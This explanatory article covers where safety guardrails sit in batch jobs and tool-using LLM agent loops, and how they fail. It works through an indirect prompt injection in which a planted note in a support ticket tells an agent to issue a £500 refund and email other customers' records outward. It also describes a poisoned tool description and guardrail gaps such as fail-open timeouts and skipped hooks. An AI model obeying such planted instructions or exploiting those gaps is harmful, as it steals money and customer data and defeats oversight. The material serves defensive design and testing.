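# Safety guardrails in batch inference and multi-step tool-using LLM pipelines: where they fail and what mitigates the failures

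## Guardrails, batch jobs and tool-using agents: the basic parts

A guardrail is a check outside a large language model that can allow, block, rewrite or pause the model's inputs, its outputs, or the actions it takes through other software. A familiar example is a chatbot filter, which checks the user's message before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user, and substitutes a refusal if either breaks a policy. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that aim to get around a model's safety training), defines guardrails similarly.

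Companies also use language models for batch jobs and agents, which don't follow this pattern of one message and one answer. In a batch job, a company submits thousands of requests in a file and collects the replies hours later, with nobody watching in between. An agent works through a task in steps, calling other software to look up a record or move money and reading the result before the next step. A check that works well on a single exchange may cover only part of what matters in either setting.

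### A support desk with 10,000 tickets

A retailer might use both a batch job and an agent. Overnight, it submits 10,000 support tickets as a batch job, which is a file of independent requests, and gets back one summary per ticket. An agent then works through the summaries one at a time with four tools, which are functions in the retailer's own software: `read_ticket` opens the full text of a ticket, `lookup_customer` fetches an account record, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_email` sends a message to an address.

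Almost all the tickets are genuine, but ticket 6,204 contains a fake internal note written by the person who filed it. The first paragraph complains, possibly truthfully, that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. The second is the fake note, which claims that a supervisor has approved a goodwill refund of £500 and tells whoever handles the ticket to email the account records of three other customers to an outside address.

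This is an indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are planted in content that a tool returns and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a malicious user request, where the person who gives the agent its task also wants the harm, such as an employee who types "refund my cousin £500". The distinction affects where to look for the problem, because the employee's request itself shows bad intent, whereas the retailer's request ("work through the queue") is innocent and the problem arrives later through a tool. *ToolSafe* also separates harmful tools from harmless tools with risky arguments. All four of the retailer's tools are harmless, and the problem with the refund and the email is in their arguments, namely an amount, a recipient and an attachment.

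### Rules, classifiers, guard models and people

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule in ordinary code, such as "no refund above the order total". It always returns the same result for the same facts and takes almost no compute, but it only works if it has those facts. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a rule engine for tool-using agents, distinguishes whether a call is well-formed from whether it is permitted. A £500 refund on the kettle has a valid order number and a valid amount, so it passes a format check. Whether the retailer permits it depends on what the order cost, whether someone has already refunded it and whether anyone authorised an exception, and the call contains none of that information.

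Rules work poorly on language, so developers train classifiers to sort text into categories such as violence or prompt injection. Microsoft uses them to flag risks in its Foundry service, and Llama Guard, a family of small open models, is another well-known example. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out a limit of Llama Guard for agents: its verdict on a command that erases a whole disk depends on the words around the command, not on the fact that the deletion can't be undone. A classifier for abusive or violent text would also miss the planted note in ticket 6,204, because the note is polite.

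In the fuller sense, a guard model is a language model that reads content, applies a written policy in its prompt, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) uses three, each with its own prompt. One looks for injected instructions in the user's messages, another looks for them in tool results, and the third assesses whether an action that changes something is supported by what the user wanted. In practice, classifiers and guard models overlap (Llama Guard is a fine-tuned language model that returns labels), and "guard model" is used for both. Both kinds also read the planted text, so the author of a ticket can write instructions for the guard as easily as for the agent.

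Human approval also fits the definition above, since it pauses an action from outside the model, although OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses the word "guardrail" only for automatic checks and lists approval alongside them. In its example, a support agent has a tool that cancels orders. When the model proposes a cancellation, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a state that the application can store. The run continues from that state once someone has approved or rejected the call. This constrains overnight jobs, because any action that needs approval must wait until someone is available to review it.

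Kachuee and colleagues let a check return one of four verdicts: allow; reflect, which gives the agent feedback so that it can correct its course; confirm, which asks the user for approval; and block. When checks return different verdicts on the same event, the strictest one applies.

A guardrail can also fail because its guard model times out or the service hosting the model goes down. A guardrail that fails open then lets the request proceed, and one that fails closed stops it. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. At the retailer, however, failing closed during a ten-minute outage in the middle of a bulk run can hold up hundreds of harmless tickets along with number 6,204.

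Guardrails are separate from the main model's own refusals. Developers train the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests, and from the outside such a refusal can look just like a filter blocking the request. If the retailer moves its overnight job to a cheaper model, the refusals change but the guardrails stay the same. *AgentTrust* describes its external check as a complement to trained safety because the check needs no retraining and can catch mistakes that the trained model still makes.

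A line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts ahead of every request) is not a guardrail either. The retailer can write "never refund more than the order total" there, and it will probably help. When Microsoft presented its Agent Control Specification, an open format for agent policies, it called such lines useful but not enforceable, because they sit in the same stream of text as user input, tool results and any text an attacker has inserted.

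### The agent loop and its seven check points

A language model cannot send an email or pay a refund by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and other code carries it out. On ticket 6,204 the cycle, or agent loop, goes like this:

1. The retailer's code assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools, the task and the overnight summary of the ticket, and sends it to the model.
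2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a function with stated arguments. Here it is `read_ticket` with the number 6204.
3. The code runs the function and gets a tool result, the full text of the ticket.
4. The code sends a new prompt that holds everything from the earlier one plus the model's reply and the tool result.
5. The model replies again. If the reply contains another tool call, the cycle repeats from step 3; if not, the loop ends.

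In Anthropic's version, the code checks the "stop reason" attached to each reply. It continues the loop if the reason is tool use and ends it for any other reason, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. Because the code resends the whole history at step 4, the planted note stays in the prompt at every later step, while the model looks up the customer, considers the refund and writes the email. Anthropic's format even puts the tool result inside a message with the user's role. The full record of a run, including its request, tool calls, tool results and replies, is called the trajectory.

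A step-level check runs after the model requests an action and before code executes it. Mou and colleagues write it as a function, *y* = *f*(*a*, *H*, *u*, *T*), where *a* is the proposed action, *H* the history of earlier actions and their results, *u* the user's request, *T* the description of the tools, if there is one, and *y* the safety verdict. Suppose *a* is a refund of £500. A check that received only *a* would have nothing to compare the amount with. *H* adds the ticket, and the customer record if the agent has already looked it up.

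Over the whole loop a check can sit at seven points:

- the **user request**, as it arrives;
- the **assembled prompt**, meaning everything the code is about to send to the model;
- the **model reply**, before the code acts on any of it;
- the **proposed tool call**, with its function name and arguments;
- the **tool result**, before it enters the next prompt;
- the **handoff or summary**, where one agent or stage passes work to another;
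- the **final output**, before it leaves the system.

Other sources divide these points differently. Microsoft's specification names eight interception points. Six match this list, and the other two cover the agent's start and shutdown. None covers a handoff, which Kachuee and colleagues treat as an event to check. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* sorts checks into input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output "rails", and puts tool calls and their results under execution. The words "input" and "output" cause the most confusion. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) instead counts tool results and stored memory among an agent's inputs, and tool calls among its outputs. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name "input guardrail" whether a product would check ticket 6,204 when the tool returns it. Products also differ in which points they check by default.

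A check at one of these points does not cover every action of that type either. According to *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026), a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. If the retailer also gave its agent a command line, the agent could send mail over its own network connection without calling `send_email`, or start a background process that kept running after the checked call had returned. Tools that the model's provider runs are another gap. Anthropic runs web search and some other tools on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the response reaches the customer, so the customer's code has no chance to stop it.

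### Three things called "batch"

The retailer's overnight run is a batch job. In the format OpenAI's *Batch API* describes, the customer uploads a text file with one request per line, each with a unique identifier, and collects the answers within 24 hours at half the normal price. One file can hold up to 50,000 requests, so the 10,000 tickets fit in a single file. Anthropic's *Batch processing* states that the service handles each request independently, so nothing in ticket 6,204 can reach the prompt for ticket 6,205.

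The problems here are mostly with supervision and bookkeeping. Nobody reads the summaries as they appear, so it matters whether anyone scans the file line by line. OpenAI warns that answers may come back in a different order from the requests. If the retailer's code matched guardrail verdicts to summaries by position instead of by identifier, it could clear the wrong ticket. Requests that fail or miss the deadline go to a separate error file, and the code must handle tickets that have no summary. Batched requests may use tools, but a loop with the retailer's own tools does not fit into a single line of the batch file, because every call needs a round trip through the retailer's code.

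Batch prompting puts several questions into one prompt, and the model answers them in one reply. The retailer might put twenty tickets under one set of instructions to save money. The note planted in ticket 6,204 could then affect the summaries of the other nineteen. A guard that returns one verdict for the whole prompt cannot identify the ticket at fault, and blocking the prompt also blocks nineteen harmless summaries.

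In server-side batching, which the retailer cannot see, a provider processes several users' requests together to keep its hardware busy. The texts remain separate, so no instruction can pass from one request to another. But the grouping can alter the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers, and the tiny differences that result can occasionally change a model's next word or a guard model's verdict on a borderline case.

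All three can occur at once. For example, each line of a batch job may hold twenty tickets, and the server may process those lines alongside other users' requests.

### Ticket 6,204 from start to finish

At night, the retailer's code pastes the ticket into its line of the batch file, below an instruction to summarise it. This works like an indirect injection because a stranger's text is next to the company's instructions, but it isn't one in the strict sense because no tool has returned anything yet. A check on the request could read the full note, but in this example we assume it fails to flag it.

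The model may flag the ticket's demand for £500 as suspicious, and a member of staff may then notice it. It may leave the note out, or it may write "Kettle arrived cracked; supervisor approved £500 refund". The last case is the bad one, because the summary has lost the odd phrasing that a detector might have recognised and now reads like the company's own record. A check at the handoff would probably pass this summary if it looked only for suspicious wording, but it could still help if it compared the claimed approval with the retailer's database.

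When the agent opens the full ticket, the note comes in again as a tool result, in its original wording. If a check there misses it as well, the model may propose `issue_refund` for £500 and then `send_email` to the outside address. Simple rules can catch both calls, because the refund exceeds the order total and the email's recipient is not the address on the customer's account. OpenAI's guide to function calling advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the code already knows, such as the order number. The guide recommends this to reduce the model's work, but doing so also prevents a planted note from steering the refund to a different order. If the note had asked for only £40 on a kettle that arrived intact, however, the refund rule would have allowed it.

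| Check point | During the overnight summary | During the agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| User request | The ticket, planted note included | "Work through the queue": nothing harmful |
| Assembled prompt | Instructions and ticket together | The whole history, with the note once the agent has opened the ticket |
| Model reply | The summary, perhaps with a false approval | Any stated plan to refund £500 |
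| Proposed tool call | None | A refund above the order total; an email to an outside address |
| Tool result | None | The note in its original wording |
| Handoff or summary | The summary on its way to the agent | None, as there is only one agent |
| Final output | The file of summaries | "Ticket 6,204 resolved" |

As the last cell shows, a check at the very end comes after the money has gone. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its guardrail just before the final reply and gives it the entire trajectory, because checks after every call would add up to a noticeable delay. Such a check could well recognise the £500 refund from the record and raise a useful alert, but only after `issue_refund` had run. Actions that can't be undone have to be checked before the call.

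### Counting errors

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tickets contain planted instructions, and a guard model reads every ticket. It flags 90 of the 100 tickets with planted instructions and 198 of the 9,900 without them.

The **miss rate** is the share of harmful items that a check lets through, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Some papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, or 90% here. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the check flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Even at that rate, 198 of the guard's 288 flags, more than two thirds, concern harmless tickets, because harmless tickets are much more common than harmful ones.

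The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful reply or action. It measures the whole system, not only the guard. Suppose the retailer blocks every flagged ticket, and the ten planted notes that the guard misses reach the model. The model ignores six of them and a refund rule stops another, so three attacks succeed and the rate is 3%. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, an attack succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model still produces the harmful result. They report the guardrail's part separately as a "pass guardrail rate", which is close to the miss rate. When the system blocks everything the guard flags, the attack success rate cannot exceed the miss rate. It may be far lower if the model resists most attacks unaided, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the guard works well.

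The figure also depends on what counts as a successful attack. If a rule blocks the £500 refund but the email with three customers' records still goes out, one evaluator may score the attempt as a failure because the attacker got no money, while another may score it as a success because the records leaked.

A check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%. Whether both rates can be zero at once depends on the policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can output any text of finite length, an error-free guard program is possible if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy. For "no refund above the order total", the algorithm only has to compare two numbers. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely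 many permissible ones. The proof does not show how often errors occur in practice.

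## Which steps agent frameworks check, according to their documentation

An agent framework is a library or service that runs the agent loop for a developer. Its documentation describes where guardrails can run in that loop, and OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft each put them in different places. With any of the three, a retailer that turned guardrails on and did nothing else would leave part of the loop unchecked. The documentation shows where a check should run, but a documented check may never run in practice, as happened in 2026 with LiteLLM, a proxy that forwards requests to model providers. The pages discussed here also don't include miss rates or false positive rates.

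### OpenAI's rules in a chain of three agents

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, developers attach guardrails to an agent or a tool. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, as of 19 March 2026, input guardrails are for what the user types, so they run only if their agent is the first in the workflow. Output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool guardrails wrap a single function and run every time an agent calls it. A tool guardrail that runs before the function can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message, or stop the whole run with an error. One that runs after the function can replace the result, which would keep the note in ticket 6,204 out of the next prompt.

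Suppose the retailer splits its agent into three. A triage agent opens the ticket and hands the case to a refunds agent, which looks up accounts and pays refunds. The refunds agent then hands the case to a correspondence agent, which sends emails and reports back. The retailer gives each agent an input guardrail and an output guardrail, and adds a tool guardrail to `issue_refund` that compares the refund amount with the order total.

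| Event | Guardrail that runs |
|---|---|
| "Work through the queue" reaches the triage agent | The triage agent's input guardrail, which finds nothing wrong |
| `read_ticket` returns the planted note | None |
| The triage agent hands over "supervisor approved £500 refund" | None |
| `lookup_customer` returns four accounts, three of them unrelated to the ticket | None |
| The refunds agent calls `issue_refund` for £500 | The tool guardrail, which rejects the call |
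| The refunds agent hands over the request to email the records | None |
| The correspondence agent calls `send_email` with an outside address | None |
| "Ticket 6,204 resolved" | The correspondence agent's output guardrail, which finds nothing wrong |

Only two of the six guardrails on the agents run, even though the configuration looks thorough, and those two check harmless sentences. A check on the refund tool blocks the refund, but the email containing three customers' records still goes out.

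OpenAI warns against relying on agent-level guardrails in such workflows and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A guardrail on `send_email` that compared the recipient with the address on file would have stopped the email whichever agent made the call. Approval requirements are also tied to the tool, so the run pauses for human approval even when the call comes after a handoff or from an agent nested inside another. Alternatively, the retailer's code could start each agent as a separate run. Each agent would then be both the first and the last agent in its run, and under OpenAI's rules all six guardrails would apply.

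Tool guardrails cover only functions the developer defines. They don't apply to hosted tools or to the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files.

OpenAI's separate Guardrails library places its checks differently. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, as of 14 November 2025, the library's `GuardrailAgent` class checks for prompt injection before and after every tool call, and runs other checks, such as those for personal data, on the agent's input and output. If a tool check detects a problem, the library by default blocks that call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. Developers can choose to halt the run instead.

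### Amazon Bedrock

Guardrails in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, check the prompt before each model call and the response after it, and an administrator can make these checks compulsory for a whole account. According to AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* (as of 27 August 2026), they don't cover the arguments of tool calls, the results that tools return, or data that passes between agents at the tool layer.

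The gap for tool results is surprising, because the agent's code sends the planted note back to the model in the next prompt, where Bedrock could check it. AWS warns that outside content can influence the agent before the model-level guardrail evaluates it. Customers can also tag the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should evaluate, in which case it would skip an untagged tool result.

AWS's remedy is three hooks, which are functions that the agent framework (here Strands Agents, Amazon's own) calls at set moments. They check the incoming message, a tool call's arguments before the tool runs, and the tool's result. The sample code sends an argument to the guardrail only if it is text, so a refund amount stored as the number 500 passes without a check. A content filter could do little with "500" anyway, but a fixed rule could compare the amount with the order, and AWS recommends combining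 its guardrails with fixed rules such as allowlists. The sample also checks tool results under the guardrail's output policies, so a retailer that had set up injection detection only for inputs would not be applying it to the ticket.

Developers can add checks in fewer places when Amazon runs the agent loop than when they run it themselves. In *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki tested the same attack on both setups. A user asked the agent to summarise a GitHub issue that contained an instruction to fetch a secret and include it in the reply. In Amazon's managed service, the developer's code runs only inside the function that carries out each tool call. This function receives the call's arguments but not the conversation, so Matsuzaki applied Amazon's guardrail to the tool's output, where it detected the dummy secret. In the self-run loop, the developer could add checks at four points, each with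 access to the full history. The guardrail flagged the text of the issue, the call for the secret, the secret itself and the final answer.

Datadog published the comparison and sells the product used in the second loop. The comparison used only one scripted attack, so it cannot give a detection rate. In the managed service, the function behind `issue_refund` is still the retailer's own code, so it can look up the order total and reject the refund. However, it can't check whether anyone in the conversation asked for a refund.

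In June 2026 Amazon added InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface that lets a developer choose different checks for different steps. The checks cover harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information. The interface returns scores from 0 to 1 but doesn't block anything, so the developer's code has to set a threshold and act on it. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, tried it on a handful of sentences. An English sentence about people who "do not deserve respect" scored 0.6 for insults and its Japanese equivalent scored 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch only the English one. Four of five such pairs scored lower in Japanese, although a prompt attack scored the same in both languages. The trial is too small to establish how the filters behave across languages, but it shows why a retailer would need to set thresholds using its own tickets.

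### Microsoft Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, has built-in protection against injected instructions from users and outside content. An organisation can add an external service that checks every tool call before it runs and returns "allow" or "block". According to Microsoft's documentation, which was in preview as of 26 February 2026, the service receives the recent conversation, the outputs of earlier tools, the proposed tool and its inputs, and the agent's stated reason for choosing that tool. These are nearly all the inputs in Mou and colleagues' definition of a step-level check.

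Tool calls trigger the external check, so the external service receives a planted note only when the agent proposes another call after reading it. If the agent writes a reply instead, the service never evaluates that reply. The external check does not run at all for older "classic" agents.

Microsoft (2026) also describes an attack that begins before any tool has run. An attacker hides instructions in the description that tells the model what an outside tool does. The agent then collects financial records and sends them to the attacker's server in a normal-looking call, while the analyst who asked the question gets an answer with no sign of the theft. Microsoft warns that no alert may fire under default settings, because each action on its own is normal for the agent. Among the seven check points, the poisoned description arrives in the assembled prompt, so checks on the user request and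 on tool results would both miss it.

The table sets the documented coverage against the seven points.

| System | Date of documentation | Points checked with guardrails on | Points left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 19 March and 25 November 2026 | User request (first agent only); final output (last agent only); calls and results of function tools that have their own guardrail | Handoffs; hosted and built-in tools; function tools without a guardrail |
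| OpenAI Guardrails library, `GuardrailAgent` | 14 November 2025 | User request; final output; tool calls and results, for prompt injection | Tool calls and results, for other risks such as personal data |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 27 August 2026 | Assembled prompt; every model reply, including the final output | Tool calls; tool results; data passed between agents |
| Bedrock Guardrails with AWS's three Strands hooks | 27 August 2026 | The same, plus the user request and any text in tool calls and results | Numbers and other non-text arguments |
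| Copilot Studio with an external check | 26 February 2026 (preview) | Proposed tool calls, with the history; built-in injection checks at unspecified points | Final output and tool results, unless another tool call follows or a built-in check covers them |

### Checks that finish too late

A guardrail can check the right step and still finish too late to prevent harm. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, and OpenAI notes that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail trips.

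Suppose the employee from the previous section types "refund my cousin £500" while the guardrail runs in parallel with the agent. If the guard model takes 1.8 seconds to flag the request, but the agent proposes the refund after 1.2 seconds and the payment goes through 0.2 seconds later, the guardrail stops the run 0.4 seconds after the payment. In blocking mode, the agent doesn't start until the guardrail has finished, so there is no refund. OpenAI's published examples set blocking mode explicitly, and a developer who leaves out that line gets the parallel default.

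A blocking check adds delay. If the guardrail takes *g* seconds and the main model takes *m*, the user waits *g* + *m* seconds with a blocking check, but only the longer of the two times with a parallel check. With *g* = 1.8 and *m* = 3, this is 4.8 seconds against 3. A parallel check therefore adds no delay when the guardrail is faster than the model, which makes it appealing for a chatbot that has no tools and can hold its answer until the check is done.

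Running checks in parallel saves less time before a tool call, because a check can prevent the call only if the tool waits for the verdict. Matsuzaki measured 1.5 to 2.2 seconds per check. The demonstration's six checks added 10.4 seconds to one short task. At that rate, the checks alone would take 29 hours for 10,000 tickets processed one at a time. The retailer could shorten this by running several agents at once, or by using fixed rules where they are enough.

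Streaming creates the same problem for output guardrails. The user sees a streamed reply as the model writes it, so a guardrail that needs the finished reply can block it only after the user has read most of it. If the reply contained an account number, blocking it then can't undo the disclosure. The application can hold the text until the check has finished, which removes the benefit of streaming, or check pieces as they arrive, which may miss a forbidden phrase split across two pieces.

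Frameworks often handle streamed replies in separate code from complete ones, so a developer who adds a check to one path has to add it to the other too. *OpenAI Agents SDK for Python guardrails*, an example project from the background-task host Trigger.dev, treats stream monitoring as a third kind of guardrail beside input and output checks. LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* lists one hook for complete replies and others for streamed ones, including one that receives the whole stream. The retailer's overnight job has no user watching, so it loses little by turning streaming off and running every check in blocking mode.

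### When the check itself breaks

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. According to OpenAI's documentation of November 2025, if a guardrail can't run, the library continues and reports that the guardrail did not trip. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, which is confusing because many engineers would use that name for the opposite behaviour. A strict setting raises an error instead.

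The documentation's example of such a failure is an invalid model name. Unlike a brief outage, this error lasts until someone corrects it. If the retailer's guard model were withdrawn or its name mistyped, every ticket would get the same "not triggered" result as one that had passed the check.

Copilot Studio gives its external check one second to respond. Visual Studio Magazine (2025) reported at the feature's launch that the agent treats a tool call as approved if no response arrives in time. Microsoft's documentation from February 2026 still lists this as the default for both timeouts and errors, but it also describes a setting that blocks the query instead. The fastest check in Matsuzaki's demonstration took 1.46 seconds, so a guard of that speed would miss the deadline every time and, under the default setting, every tool call would go ahead. Microsoft Defender can serve as the external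 check and may well be faster, but an organisation that builds its own check needs to measure its response time first.

The argument for failing open is that most requests are harmless and an outage at a security supplier shouldn't stop the retailer's business. If one unchecked ticket in 10,000 leads to a £500 loss, each unchecked ticket costs the retailer 5p on average, so stopping makes sense when delaying a ticket costs less than that. An hour's delay to an overnight queue costs next to nothing. Losing a live-chat customer because the agent has stopped may cost more than 5p, so failing open may be reasonable there for tools that only read public information.

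This estimate assumes that outages occur at random. If an attacker can cause them, for instance by padding a ticket with enough text to make the check time out, the unchecked tickets are the harmful ones and the average no longer applies. Some losses, such as a leak of customer records, are also hard to price and impossible to reverse. Both are reasons to fail closed for tools that make payments or send data out.

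In Matsuzaki's sample code for the managed service, the function withholds the content if an error occurs during a blocking check, but returns the content unchecked if nobody has entered a guardrail ID.

### The LiteLLM hooks that never ran

Applications send their requests to LiteLLM, which forwards them to whichever model provider the company uses. This makes it a convenient place for guardrails, which LiteLLM can run as hooks just before sending a request to the model.

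Eric-c (April 2026) reported in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)* that two of these hooks did nothing on ordinary chat requests. One was meant to block banned words, and the other to send text to Microsoft's Azure Content Safety service. Both first checked whether the call type was "completion". The proxy labelled chat requests "acompletion", so the check failed each time and the hooks exited without reading the text. When Eric-c added "bannedword" to the list and sent a message containing it, the request reached the model.

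In a mirrored copy of LiteLLM's code, the Azure hook tests for the label "completion". The proxy sends that label in an older LiteLLM change, *fix(proxy_server.py): fix callback check order*. Someone probably changed the label later without updating the hooks, although the evidence for the new label is Eric-c's report. In November 2026, the sample hook in LiteLLM's documentation still listed "completion" and not "acompletion", so a developer who based a guardrail on it could repeat the mistake.

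The official vulnerability record, VulDB's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), lists versions 1.82.0 to 1.82.5 as affected and describes an attacker who manipulates the prompt. This description is misleading because, according to Eric-c, any ordinary request gets past the hooks. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* better describes the fault as one where administrators believe their checks are active while no validation runs. Red Hat considers it a problem of confidence in controls that gives attackers no way to run code or steal data. It rates the severity 4.3 out of 10, while VulDB rates it 6.3.

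The maintainers have given no clear public response. According to VulDB, the vendor had early notice, but the record links to no advisory from LiteLLM. Recent security posts on LiteLLM's blog, up to November 2026, cover other matters, including a malicious release that attackers pushed through the project's pipeline in October. The vulnerability databases also differ on whether a fix exists. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026) listed none in June, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51211 · Berriai · Litellm* (2026) recommends version 1.82.6. An administrator would have to test whether an upgrade restores the checks.

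LiteLLM has had at least two other faults of this sort. In earlier versions, if an administrator pointed the configuration at a hook's class (the template in the code) instead of an instance made from it, LiteLLM started normally and served traffic but never ran the hook. According to LiteLLM, those versions gave no error or log line, and newer versions refuse to start with that configuration. The other fault affected guardrails set for a particular model. michelligabriele (2026), in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*, found that after the model replied, these guardrails ran on streamed replies but not on non-streamed ones. Bulk pipelines are likely to use non-streamed replies. LiteLLM merged the fix, about five lines of code, in March 2026.

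### Testing with a known-bad input

With all three faults, traffic flows and the guardrail blocks nothing, which is also what an administrator would see when no input needs blocking. An administrator can tell the difference by using the same route as real traffic to send an input that the guardrail must block. An older edition of LiteLLM's documentation, *Enterprise Features*, includes such a test for the banned-word hook. It puts "hello" on the list and sends the message "Hello world!". Anyone who repeated that test after upgrading to an affected version would have found the fault quickly.

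A test that calls the LiteLLM hook directly with a banned word and the label "completion" would pass even if the live proxy let the same word through. The retailer should therefore send its test through the real endpoint, once with streaming and once without, and repeat both after every upgrade. It should also check that a harmless message gets through, because a guardrail that blocks everything would pass the banned-word test.

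Other check points need their own versions of the test. To test the check on tool results, the retailer can file a dummy ticket containing a phrase that the check must catch. To test the check on tool calls, it can have the agent attempt an excessive refund on a dummy order, using a payment function that moves no money. To test whether a guardrail fails open, it can set an invalid guard model name in a copy of the live system and see whether the dummy ticket gets through.

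Sample code also needs testing with an input that the guardrail should block. AWS suggests testing its hooks by asking the agent for the latest news on AI security. If nothing in that exchange trips the guardrail, the result looks the same as if the hooks had never run. In OpenAI's SDK documentation of March 2026, the sample input guardrail is meant to stop maths homework, but its condition is inverted, so it trips on everything except maths homework. The sample does include an input that should be blocked, an equation to solve, and when the guardrail lets it through, the program prints that this is unexpected.

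## How checks are applied to batch files

A retailer can test its guardrails with live requests and still have no check on its overnight job, because a batch job reaches the model by a different route. Suppose the retailer sends all its traffic through a gateway (a proxy such as LiteLLM). With a live request, the gateway receives the text of the ticket and later the reply, and can check both. A batch job goes like this:

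1. The retailer's code writes the batch file of 10,000 requests.
2. It uploads the file through the gateway and gets back a file ID.
3. It asks the provider to create a job. This request contains the file ID but none of the tickets' text.
4. The provider runs the requests on its own servers.
5. The code downloads a file of results.

A guardrail that runs only on chat requests does nothing here, because no chat request passes through the gateway. The upload is a file transfer, and the request that creates the job contains no ticket text. Unless the gateway opens the file during the upload, it forwards all 10,000 tickets unchecked.

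### LiteLLM's scan at upload

According to LiteLLM's *Batch API Guardrails*, LiteLLM runs its guardrails when a batch file is uploaded, because that is the only time it holds the records. It applies every guardrail that normally runs before a model call, with no extra setting. It scans each record separately and gives those addressed to the chat endpoint the same checks as a live chat message. A hook that silently skips chat requests, like the two Eric-c reported, would presumably also skip them in a batch file.

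If no guardrail masks or blocks a record, LiteLLM submits it unchanged. If a guardrail masks part of the record, such as a phone number, LiteLLM submits the masked version. If a guardrail blocks the record, LiteLLM drops it from the file and submits the remaining records. The upload response gives the number of records submitted and lists each masked or dropped record by identifier and line number. For a dropped record, it also includes the guardrail's name, if the guardrail provided it, but not the reason.

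LiteLLM refuses the whole upload in four cases:

- The guardrails block every record, which would leave an empty job.
- LiteLLM can't reach a guardrail, or the guardrail fails for a reason unrelated to the content.
- A record triggers a guardrail that would normally send sensitive content to a different model. The whole file goes to one provider, so LiteLLM can't reroute a single record.
- A record contains nothing for a guardrail to read.

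Under the rule on rerouting, one ticket containing the sensitive content can hold up the retailer's other 9,999 tickets until someone removes that ticket's line from the file. The error message identifies the line.

LiteLLM's documentation is inconsistent about outages. According to one passage, LiteLLM refuses the upload if it can't reach a guardrail, even one set to fail closed, because dropping an uninspected record would lose data. According to another, such an outage looks the same as a real block, and the user has to check the guardrail named in the report. The retailer therefore can't assume that a guardrail inspected every ticket marked "dropped". With a guardrail that fails open, uninspected tickets would look like ones that had passed.

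Some guardrails never apply to batch records. A guardrail that runs only on replies has nothing to check at upload, so a retailer that relied on one to catch false approvals in summaries would not have that check for its overnight batch. LiteLLM also skips guardrails that an administrator has attached to one deployment (a particular configured model), because it applies those only after choosing where to send a request, and batch uploads don't go through that step. But a record can't opt out of the guardrails the retailer selected, because LiteLLM ignores instructions in the record to skip them.

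### Portkey's check on the results

Portkey, another gateway, checks the replies as well. According to Portkey's *Guardrails for Batches*, the customer uploads the file to Portkey and creates a job with a configuration that names input and output guardrails. Portkey applies the input guardrails and sends the provider a new version of the file. When the provider has finished, the job enters an intermediate state while Portkey checks the replies. The job becomes "completed" only after these checks, and the final output file contains the checked replies.

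With this order, a program that waits for "completed" can't pick up the summaries too early. Output guardrails that look for unsupported approvals could then catch the false £500 claim before the retailer's agent reads it. However, Portkey supports guardrails on batch jobs only through this configuration, so a job submitted without it would presumably run unchecked.

As of August 2026, the documentation for Portkey, now called Prisma AIRS AI Gateway, doesn't describe how the gateway reports requests that its guardrails remove. The retailer would have to find them by comparing its original file with the output.

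### What the providers filter

A provider may run its own filters on batch records, whether or not the customer uses a gateway. Microsoft confirms this most clearly in *Getting started with Azure OpenAI batch deployments*, which states that content filters work on batch deployments as they do on others. The sample result for a chat request includes verdicts on hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence for both the prompt and the reply, plus a jailbreak verdict for the prompt. The sample for the newer Responses format has an empty filter field, so a customer using that format may not be able to confirm from each row that the filters ran.

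According to Google's *Batch Mode*, the reference for the Gemini API as of September 2025, every request in a batch can carry safety settings, and the API blocks prompts and replies that fail them. Default thresholds apply when a request sets none. A bug in the code that writes the batch file could therefore loosen the filter for some tickets and not others. The settings cover hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and civic integrity. None of these five categories fits the note in ticket 6,204.

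OpenAI doesn't mention content filtering in its batch guide. In *Structured output on batch-api giving incomplete results*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that failed rows had ended with the reason "content_filter". That suggests a filter runs on at least some batch replies, but one user's report isn't enough to tell which requests it covers.

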